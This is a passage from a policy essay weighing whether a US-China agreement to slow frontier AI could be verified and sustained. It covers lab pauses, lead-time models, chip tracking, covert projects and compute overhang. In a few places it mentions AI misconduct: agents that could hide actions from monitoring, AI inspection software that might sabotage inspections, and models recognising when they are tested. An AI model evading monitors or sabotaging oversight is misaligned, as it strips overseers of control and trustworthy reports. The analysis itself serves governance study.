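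OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone outside OpenAI had to approve the restart.

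Neither Anthropic nor Google is known to have stopped training when OpenAI did. Anthropic's pause in the summer was a response to its own incidents, and Reuters reported that the company launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped. 9to5Google reported that Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. These launches are only indirect evidence that training continued, because a company may finish training a model well before announcing it.

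These pauses are a poor test of the objection because they were short. A company only one month ahead could stop for 11 days and still be ahead. The pauses also dealt with a danger that came from the companies' own agents. When OpenAI stopped running agents that might attack outsiders, it removed that danger for the moment, whatever its competitors did.

The objection is stronger against a long pause meant to gain time before superintelligence. No leading company has tried one, although Anthropic said in November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the company felt urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government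 help because competition discourages anyone from slowing down alone.

### How long a lead lasts after a halt

The United States may have more room to stop than any single company. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies are about six months ahead of Chinese ones. Gan shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* why China could take longer than that to catch up if the United States stopped.

In his model, the country that is behind advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, a. Copying the leader also closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

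T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u), where u = δ × G / a

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, measured at the moment of the halt. At u = 3.9, copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. If copying also closes 13.2% of the gap each month, the formula gives ln(4.9) / 0.132, or about 12 months.

The table follows this case month by month, with the gap set at 100 units when the leader halts.

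| Months after the halt | Gap left | Monthly progress from copying | Monthly progress from own research | Total monthly progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.2 | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 13 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A six-month lead means that the follower, at its starting speed, would close the 100-unit gap in six months. But the follower slows as it nears the halted leader, because it has less left to copy. After six months it has closed 69 units and is moving at less than half its original speed, and it needs another six months to close the remaining 31.

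The AI Futures Project proposed that a six-month lead would last twelve months. Gan assumed this and worked backwards to find how much of the follower's progress would have to come from copying. That share would be 94% if a four-month lead lasted a year, and 58% if an eight-month lead did. Nobody has measured the real share.

The result depends heavily on that share. In Gan's fuller simulation, where computing power keeps growing, a follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in six months. If it also had as much computing power as the leader, it would take 4.4 months. The case for the United States pausing alone therefore depends on whether Chinese companies mostly copy. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks they largely do.

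A government could also try to make its lead last longer. In Gan's simulation, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, for instance by restricting chips, extends the twelve months to 13.5. Halving the rate of copying through better security extends them to 14.9. The kind of open research Plan A requires would make the lead end sooner if only one country adopted it, because its rival would have more to copy.

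The leader can slow down without stopping completely, and the follower never overtakes it as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the simulation, that research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan assumes that doubling research speed takes four times as much computing power, so the leader could stay ahead with less than 2% of the computing power it usually uses for research, or 0.86% of its total computing power.

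With 0.5% of its total, it would fall behind after about 20 months. A leader that stayed close to the minimum would keep its lead but have almost no time to react if its rival sped up.

### When one country's limits raise the risk

A country can stay ahead and still make the world less safe. Gan compares several domestic rules that a leading country might adopt while a follower six months behind races at full speed. Gan uses the same assumed inputs that gave an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race.

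The last column assumes that the danger continues until both countries reach top-expert-level AI, while the other columns assume that it ends when the first country does. The middle two columns split the total by which country's AI causes the catastrophe, so they add up to it apart from rounding.

| What the leader does | Total risk | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Total risk if both continue |
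|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Uses 0.85% for capability research and 25% for safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Requires research to use models several months old | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
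| Limits its monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

The second row seriously weakens the objection. The risk falls to 29% if only the leader pauses, compared with 27% if both countries do. The leader stops just after AI has automated programming, when its systems are still fairly safe. Gan assumes that the follower's systems pose no danger until they reach the same level, which takes the whole year. The leader then resumes with more computing power and still finishes first.

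The last two rows support the objection. Without the follower, the limit on monthly risk would lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68%. When the follower is racing, both rules raise the total risk because they slow the leader most when AI is already very capable. This gives the follower, whose safety research is weaker, time to reach similar capability.

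This result is a problem for proposals that begin with American rules, such as Amodei's waiting period and the AI Futures Project's limit on risk. Supporters can reply that they also want to slow China, through chip controls or a later agreement. But by Gan's figures, a country that expects to act alone for long would do better to pause early in the rise of AI than to adopt limits that take effect late.

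How far one country should slow down also depends on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes. If it does, cutting capability research from 5% of compute to 0.85% raises the risk of catastrophe from 41% to 67%, because the follower gets closer to finishing. If the danger continues until both countries finish, the same cut lowers the risk from 86% to 67%. Even the best rule in the last column leaves a two-in-three chance of catastrophe.

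Gan fixes the follower's behaviour in advance, so the follower does not speed up when it sees a chance to win or slow down because the leader has set an example. His figures therefore cannot show whether American rules would make Chinese ones more likely, as Kokotajlo hopes. Kokotajlo mentioned to Lawfare that the United States could simply act well and hope China did the same, but Plan A's list of options for politicians does not include this.

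### Why China might or might not want a deal

If both countries paused together under inspection, neither would fall behind the other. Gan illustrates the choice with invented payoffs, in which each government gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 3.2. Both governments prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do even better by secretly continuing while the other paused, so both would race unless cheating could be caught.

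Plan A predicts that China will want an agreement because it is behind. The AI Futures Project thinks being behind will look more frightening to China as AI improves and the American advantage in computing power extends the lead.

An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether Chinese leaders would see their position this way. The critic estimates the American lead in AI models at about eight months and is unsure whether it will grow. China leads in electricity generation, batteries, industrial and humanoid robots, rare earths and several other industries that AI may need. Leaders who see their country as rising might not accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to prevent a defeat they do not expect.

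One of the plan's authors replied that China would have much less reason to want a deal if it caught up, or if it failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but that the United States would then have more reason to want one. This is true, but it means the country in the lead will usually be least interested in an agreement. The best time to negotiate may be when neither government is sure who is ahead, or when both fear losing control of their own systems.

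The same critic points out that Plan A gives no procedure for settling disputes. In an example from the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban that covers both countries. The critic compares this unfavourably with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures are supposed to produce different outcomes than a contest of strength would.

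The author answered that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He also thought open research and case-by-case bargaining would improve on the present situation even without formal procedures. He may be right about how the agreement would work once it existed. The lack of formal procedures matters more when governments decide whether to sign, because each would be giving its main rival new ways to damage its economy. Kokotajlo's example of the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union shows that enemies can cooperate without detailed rules, but the allies were already fighting a common enemy.

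### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States government has not offered to slow down. The Associated Press reported that President Trump said in late September 2026 that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, none of which limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

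Trump repeated his opposition at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November. He rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", but added that people had to watch it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He then took a somewhat milder line, telling Fox News that both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

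US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview after Trump's summit with Xi that the United States "must stay ahead". He argued that leading American AI companies were the country's best defence against Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers. On 16 November the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent also said that China was probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, the United States could pause alone with less risk of losing its lead than its policy assumes, but he gave that estimate while defending the controls he credits with keeping China behind.

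Kokotajlo told Lawfare that very strict export controls are a moderate version of Plan B. But Plan B would use the added lead for safety, and the administration has not promised to do that. Current American policy is closer to a race in which one side also tries to hold back the other.

China's leaders speak more favourably about joint safety work. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presents this as a clear contrast with Trump's position.

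The contrast is smaller on pace. Xi did not propose a limit on capability or offer to admit inspectors, and the Global Times had already dismissed Amodei's proposal. A country that is behind also risks little by praising cooperation while it catches up. Beijing's statements are therefore consistent with Plan A's prediction that China would be interested in a deal, but they are weak evidence for it.

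### The dialogue between the two governments

On 25 and 26 September, after Xi visited Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are similar, except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "super intelligence". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and China's State Council said in November.

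In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks were meant to help the governments share methods for testing models, alert each other to serious incidents and try to avoid misunderstandings, while continuing to compete (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not mention a slower pace among these aims.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement was the main result for AI, but it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. News accounts of the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness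 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The incident channel is a modest but useful step. It resembles part of the second stage on Scher and colleagues' path to a treaty, but that stage also includes warnings about large training runs, which neither government has promised to give. The military understanding covers how armies use AI but doesn't limit how capable it may become. It has no written text, and neither side has said how it would check the other's compliance.

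So the two governments are not offering the mutual restraint that would answer the objection. They could still do so later, and even Plan A's scenario has no agreement until 2029. A government that had just lost control of one of its own systems might judge the risks of a race very differently.

### Public opinion

In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that its speed was about right and 8% that it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was too fast. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

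About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China. These answers suggest that voters would support a president who slowed AI down, and that rivalry with China worries them less than it worries the administration. They do not show that voters would accept a ten-year delay or Chinese inspectors in American data centres, because the questions reported were much more general.

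That support seems to have a limit. In a September CBS News poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China (*Will AI harm humans?*). The United States could do both while its lead lasts. After that, it could stay ahead at the slower pace only if China slowed down too.

Some politicians want to go further than these voters. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it could not wait until 2027.

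## Whether cheating could be detected

An agreement between rivals is safe to keep only if each side can find out what the other is doing. Inspectors would have to learn where the chips are, what their owners use them for, and what researchers are working on. Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects, whereas a computation leaves only indirect traces and a new idea may leave none.

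Inspectors could miss some hidden chips as long as they discovered a serious breach early enough for the other side to respond before the cheater's advance became decisive. The other side would have more time if the hidden project were small and slow, so estimates of what such a project could achieve matter as much as the inspections.

### Where the chips are

Most proposals limit chips because few firms make them and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors would start with chips for the same reasons. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, adds that the computing power used to train frontier AI has doubled about every six months for a decade.

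Under Plan A, chip companies could sell only to licensed customers, and auditors in the factories would check where each new chip went. Owners would move existing chips to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where the other country's auditors could inspect them. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that similar sales rules already exist, so the plan would mainly tighten them and let both countries join the auditing.

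Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors could account for most of the world's AI chips by visiting a few companies. But all five are American, so it is easier for China to check the United States than for the United States to check China.

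*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than trying to find secret data centres. Inspectors would begin with owners' declarations, site visits and factory records, then use cameras to check that no declared chip left its building.

In future, servers around the world might check a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. This could spare governments some inspection visits, but chips would need to protect their identifying keys better than they do now.

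The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, because most data centres are large and companies such as Nvidia and TSMC keep customer records. The group also modelled a secret Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, assuming the United States carries out the plan competently. It gave an 80% chance that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 1.5% of chips left untraced in the first estimate is slightly above that range.

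These figures are judgements about an event with no close precedent. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. Alexander applies the 98.5% both to all existing chips and to China's alone, but a small share of the world's chips could be a large share of one country's. If China owned a tenth of the world's computing power, hiding 1.4% of the world total would mean hiding 14% of its own.

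American export controls have not kept chips out of China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into the country through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. The wide range shows that outside researchers can detect large-scale smuggling but cannot measure it precisely.

The evidence from chip smuggling understates what inspectors could find, because nobody was able to enter Chinese data centres to look for the smuggled chips. But it shows that sales records alone would miss many chips, and that China's opening declaration would need thorough checks.

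### What the chips are doing

An inspector who has counted the chips in a data centre cannot tell by looking whether they are serving customers or training a new model. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of record-keeping that could settle this. The owner keeps a register of everything the chips do, and inspectors rerun some of the recorded jobs in a data centre that both countries trust to see whether the results match. The owner then has to show that the hours not accounted for are too few for a forbidden training run.

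The register would have to be very complete. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s can account for 99% of the chips' time. In a 30-day month, 72,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, which at 10¹⁵ useful operations a second is enough for about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Four such months would provide enough computation to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, though training a model the size of GPT-4 at this rate would take more than six years. Small gaps are therefore a bigger problem for a strict moratorium than for Plan A, which permits much larger models.

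The next table compares the main methods that Scher and Thiergart review. The judgements of readiness are theirs, from November 2024.

| Method | Readiness | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras on site | Usable at once | The site's layout and the number of chips |
| Chips that report their location | Needs chips that resist tampering better | Perhaps only a general location |
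| Slow connections between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | The site's equipment, but no code |
| Re-running recorded jobs | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code, data and models, if that data centre leaks |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Under two years to design and test one version | Very little, if the processor is secure |
| Testing a rival's models on protected hardware | Simple versions soon, but present chips may not withstand a government's attack | The model or the test, if the protection fails |
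| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable at once | Anything the staff know |

Scher and Thiergart consider slow connections especially promising. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the world. The outside connection is fast enough to serve customers but too slow for the chips to join a larger training run. The secure processor could also compare the contents of a chip's memory with the job the owner declared, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

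Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, provided they admit inspectors wherever the technology falls short. Harack, Trager and colleagues, however, judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort.

The two reports differ mainly in how much access they assume. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work even though no military would let a rival's inspectors read its code. They also assume that developers can train a model across many small sites almost as well as in one large one, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. A plan that works under all these conditions would also work under easier ones.

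Their solution has two parts. Technicians would install simple devices in data centres solely for verification. The two countries would also build a separate data centre and check every part of it together. Computers there would examine secret workloads and report to each government only whether the other had kept the rules. Harack and colleagues expect AI inside weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years, but that matters less for a delay because the most capable models need data centres.

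Alexander forecasts that Plan A's monitoring equipment will take one to two years to prepare. He has recommended grants to organisations building it, so he probably knows the work well. Scher and Thiergart gave a similar figure for one version of the secure processor, but warned that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research.

By late 2026 engineers had begun small trials. The hardware company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system to re-run computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes the results, including the failures. Such attacks are a better test than a demonstration, but the trials involve only a few racks, a tiny fraction of those in the world's data centres.

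A treaty signed before the devices were ready would be much more disruptive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey of the field, the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He says he is not an expert, but his conclusion fits Harack and colleagues' judgement. If the devices for Plan A were late, governments might have to switch off services that people use every day.

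Even people who are undecided about a slowdown have a reason to support research on verification. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the drawbacks, but they still want the United States to speed up work on verification because it costs little and would keep an agreement possible.

### What researchers are working on

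Plan A would leave much of the checking to rival companies, which could see each other's work. The moratorium treaty would ban some research, so inspectors would have to make sure nobody was doing it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help with the harder job of verifying limits on research. Some apply to known laboratories and declared chips, and others to projects that inspectors do not know exist. Aaron Scher, who also worked on the treaty, leaves open which research governments should ban.

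Research is hard to police because early experiments need few chips. Scher cites an investigation of the new methods behind the language models DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Developers needed fewer than eight H100 equivalents for about half of those methods. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, and the draft treaty's chip rules start at twice that size.

Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and several of the most important advances bring different benefits at different scales. Researchers therefore need bigger clusters to find out whether an idea is useful, and inspectors are more likely to notice bigger clusters. Inspectors could also review the code for training runs on declared chips for unfamiliar methods, which would make it hard for a secret group to exploit a discovery in the world's largest data centres.

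The number of people to watch is limited too. Estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. He guesses that a criminal ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

Scher puts most trust in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to find secret projects. These methods need no new technology and work best against a project with many employees, any of whom might talk. The US securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has awarded more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

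Known laboratories would face closer supervision. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI agreement could similarly place auditors in laboratories. Software could read all the code and alert a person only when it found a likely violation, which would protect most trade secrets. But inspectors would need to know that the software had seen everything and that nobody had fooled it. If the software was itself an advanced AI, they would also have to trust it not to sabotage the inspection.

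Inspectors could test a laboratory's models for improvements that its declared work did not explain. Finding one would give them a reason to investigate, but not proof of cheating, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict how capable a training run will make a model, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

Until AI can do the research itself, a secret project needs both human experts and chips. After that it needs only chips, and governments lose much of the evidence that comes from people. Scher therefore regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. AI systems doing research would be easier to supervise than human researchers in one respect, since few people would object to inspectors reading everything an AI writes, but inspectors could do this only on chips they knew about.

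The risk of covert projects favours an early agreement. A member of the AI Futures Project has written that such projects become much more worrying if Plan A starts deep into an intelligence explosion. In the Plan A story, the agreement begins a year before AI can automate programming, and he thinks an earlier start would be even better.

### How far a covert project could get

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that China could divert chips equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. That is roughly half a percent of the world's stock when the agreement begins in the scenario, but about three-quarters of all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures.

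The group still expects a hidden project to fall behind, and to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Auditors in the factories would make it hard for the project to get new chips, and by 2034 the declared stock would be about 40,000 times as large as the project's. The project therefore could not copy the larger training runs that the Consortium favours. One reader took the plan's branch about a covert Chinese project to mean that top-expert-level AI would arrive in about 2043 and superintelligence a year later.

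On that reading, the project would succeed only three or four years after the planned handover in 2040, and that margin would shrink if governments extended the pause. The project would also only have to get past the top-expert level at which the declared systems pause, not match everyone else's computing power.

Critics object that better methods keep reducing the computing power a given task needs. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a project hides a share h of the world's computing power, and that each year the same task takes g times less of it. The hidden chips can then do what the world's entire stock could do at the start after

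t = ln(1/h) / ln(g) years

| Computing power a task needs, compared with a year earlier | Hidden share 0.5% | Hidden share 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One third (g = 3) | 4.8 years | 3.8 years |
| Half (g = 2) | 7.6 years | 6.1 years |
| Two thirds (g = 1.5) | 13 years | 10 years |
| Five sixths (g = 1.2) | 29 years | 23 years |

The first row matches the rate that the treaty's drafters cite for recent years. The calculation is much cruder than the group's own model. No project has ever needed all the world's chips, so the hidden one might succeed sooner. On the other hand, its chips would wear out, and its staff would have to get other people's methods working on their own equipment. But the table suggests that "more than a decade" is plausible only if the methods available to a cheat improve far more slowly than they have lately.

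Plan A would do little to slow the spread of AI methods, because it calls for research to be published and relies on companies having less reason to make discoveries. The treaty's ban on some research would slow the spread more directly, but it would also leave the world with weaker AI if a secret project succeeded. A member of the AI Futures Project suggested that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give a substantial one during a worldwide halt, when nobody else was advancing.

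The sudden discovery of a much more efficient method would be worse than steady improvement. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common rough estimate for the human brain. By that measure, a project with 1.5 million H100s would have the raw computing power of more than a million brains and would lack only a method as efficient as the brain's. Some researchers expect small experiments to produce such a method. If they are right, tens of thousands of groups could eventually build superintelligence, and counting chips would not stop them.

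Supporters of Plan A reply that most past advances in algorithms helped only at large scale, and the evidence Scher cites partly supports them. But it is hard to predict from past advances whether someone will find a completely different approach, and no inspection system based on chips could be guaranteed to detect that.

A secret project would also have to stay secret for years. The figure of 1.5 million chips is what China could divert at the start, and doesn't include the chance that someone finds them later. If inspectors and spies had a 10% chance of finding the project each year, they would have about a 65% chance of finding it within ten years. At 20% a year, the chance would be 89%.

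Members of the AI Futures Project think a project of this size would very likely be discovered. They also expect better lie detectors and monitoring to make governments very confident by 2040 that no such project exists. The hope for better lie detectors is speculative. American intelligence agencies require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening people.

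### When the evidence is ambiguous

The group's range for hidden chips depends on the word "unambiguous", because the United States might see many signs of a smaller or larger project without being sure what they meant. In a present-day example from Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap could reflect smuggling or a difference in how the two customs offices count goods in transit.

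Even a good warning sign can leave room for doubt. Suppose that, before any evidence arrives, there is a 5% chance that a rival is running a secret project. A warning sign appears in 80% of cases where a project exists and 10% of cases where none does. Seeing the sign raises the chance of a project to only about 30%, so a leader who wanted to keep the agreement could honestly say that the rival was probably innocent. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the chance to 77%, and a third to 96%. Harack and colleagues recommend combining detection methods because each has its own weaknesses. Combining them helps most when no single kind of error affects them all.

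Some critics of Plan A think its real weakness is the people who would interpret the evidence. Inspectors can report a gap in the accounts, but an official still has to decide whether it is a clerical mistake. A president who had staked his reputation on the agreement, or a regulator close to the company involved, would have reason to accept an innocent explanation. Plan A's own description of how the agreement might fail includes regulators who defer too much to companies and decision-makers who underestimate risks because they want their own side to succeed.

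The AI Futures Project relies more on incentives than on good character. Its threat to destroy data centres if the agreement fails, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", gives each government a strong reason not to cheat openly. The threat may also make officials slower to recognise cheating, because a formal accusation could do their own country so much harm. A hostile leader, on the other hand, could treat an accounting error as proof of a breach.

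Governments may leave even strong inspection powers unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. If inspectors under an AI treaty routinely made surprise visits, a government could have a suspicious site checked without first accusing its rival of cheating.

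## Whether a slowdown could last ten years

Inspections can detect cheating but cannot stop a government from leaving the agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, treats a breakdown of the agreement as a bigger danger than a secret project. The author gives about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the agreed programme or comes close enough to force governments to respond. A colleague gives a roughly 50% chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously weakened within ten years.

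If the risk of a breakdown were constant, a 50% chance over ten years would mean about 7% a year, and about a 30% chance that the agreement would break down during Plan A's five-year hold. But the risk would probably change, because chips and methods that a defector could use would accumulate for as long as the agreement lasted.

### Chips and methods that pile up

Researchers call this stock of unused capability an overhang. It is central to Tom Davidson's criticism of Plan A in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026). Under the plan, governments hold back better algorithms from about 2030 but let companies build far more data centres. Davidson compares this to people who stop a fire outside their city and then fill the city with wooden structures to study the fire.

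The plan projects that the world's computing power will grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses the plan's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast as in 2030 if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040.

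Larsen (2026) gives a slightly higher figure in *Plan A*, a blog post published the day after the plan. His best guess is that cutting compute to a tenth makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. The table applies these figures to an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 chips.

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | Length if the deal fails in 2033 | Length if the deal fails in 2040 |
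|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

The last column deserves little weight, because nobody knows whether a rule about one tenfold change holds across four. In the forum discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reader also objects that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a developer has, such as waiting a week for an experiment to finish. If such steps made up a tenth of the year's work, the explosion would last at least five weeks. That would still give two governments very little time to notice what is happening and negotiate.

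Unused methods would accumulate too, because companies would publish even the discoveries that the Consortium banned from use. A defector could start using all these methods almost immediately.

More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion. Suppose each party had a 1% chance of defecting in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would defect within ten years would be 18% with two parties and 70% with twelve. A party that feared another was about to defect might defect first.

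How much the overhang matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Davidson points out that if a race were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the plan could create a new danger. His criticism is therefore strongest for people who are only moderately worried about AI.

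### Slowing the chips instead

Davidson proposes instead to ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. A defector would then have less unused compute to exploit, so governments would find it easier to go slowly and to stop when they needed to.

This would make some safety work harder. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text. With a fixed stock of chips, they would be more tempted to use efficient models that reason in neuralese, internal codes that people cannot read. Davidson replies that people will have to learn to align such models eventually. Better software would also leak to covert projects more easily than chips would. To limit the leaks, he suggests stronger security, methods that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on chips outside the legitimate projects.

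He is not sure which approach is safer, but he would start with software because governments could change course later. If the new models proved hard to align, governments could add data centres, whereas demolishing valuable data centres would meet enormous resistance. This is a good argument, but software progress is not fully reversible either.

Larsen replied that someone could design a version of Plan A that limits capability mainly through compute, and he accepted that it would be more enforceable than the published version. He also wants researchers to develop a plan for "GPU arms control", in which countries would agree to limit how many AI chips they own or produce.

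*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the growth in compute, partly because spare chips let developers choose safer but less efficient methods. The author estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of all progress if half of it came from bigger training runs and half from better methods and data. The figures behind this estimate imply that they could use about two-thirds if all the progress came from methods and data. Davidson's approach would therefore either help covert projects more or need much more secrecy, which would weaken the open research that Plan A relies on.

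### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A would deal with the overhang mainly by letting the United States and China threaten to destroy each other's share of it. American companies would build their new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, next to the United States. The chips would work only while they received encrypted messages from the rival government. If China found that the United States had broken the agreement, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. Each country would also put its new chip factories and robots in zones that its rival could easily attack.

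The locations are meant to make destruction of the equipment likely and war less likely. An American government could not defend a site in Mongolia against China, so it would destroy the equipment as its staff left, and nobody would need to bomb the site. If the sites were farther from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, one might capture and keep them, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble.

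Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", where its rival could not destroy them. The size of these stocks would reflect the balance of power before the agreement. Governments could add large numbers of chips that can run only models with strong safety features, so that some of the benefits would survive if the agreement collapsed.

If the threat worked, a defector would lose the extra computing power before it could use it, and any new race would begin with roughly as many chips as the old one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier proposed a related deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. This sabotage does not need the rival's consent, whereas under Plan A each government would agree in advance to make its own data centres easy to destroy, which should make destroying them faster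 and less violent.

### How the threat could fail

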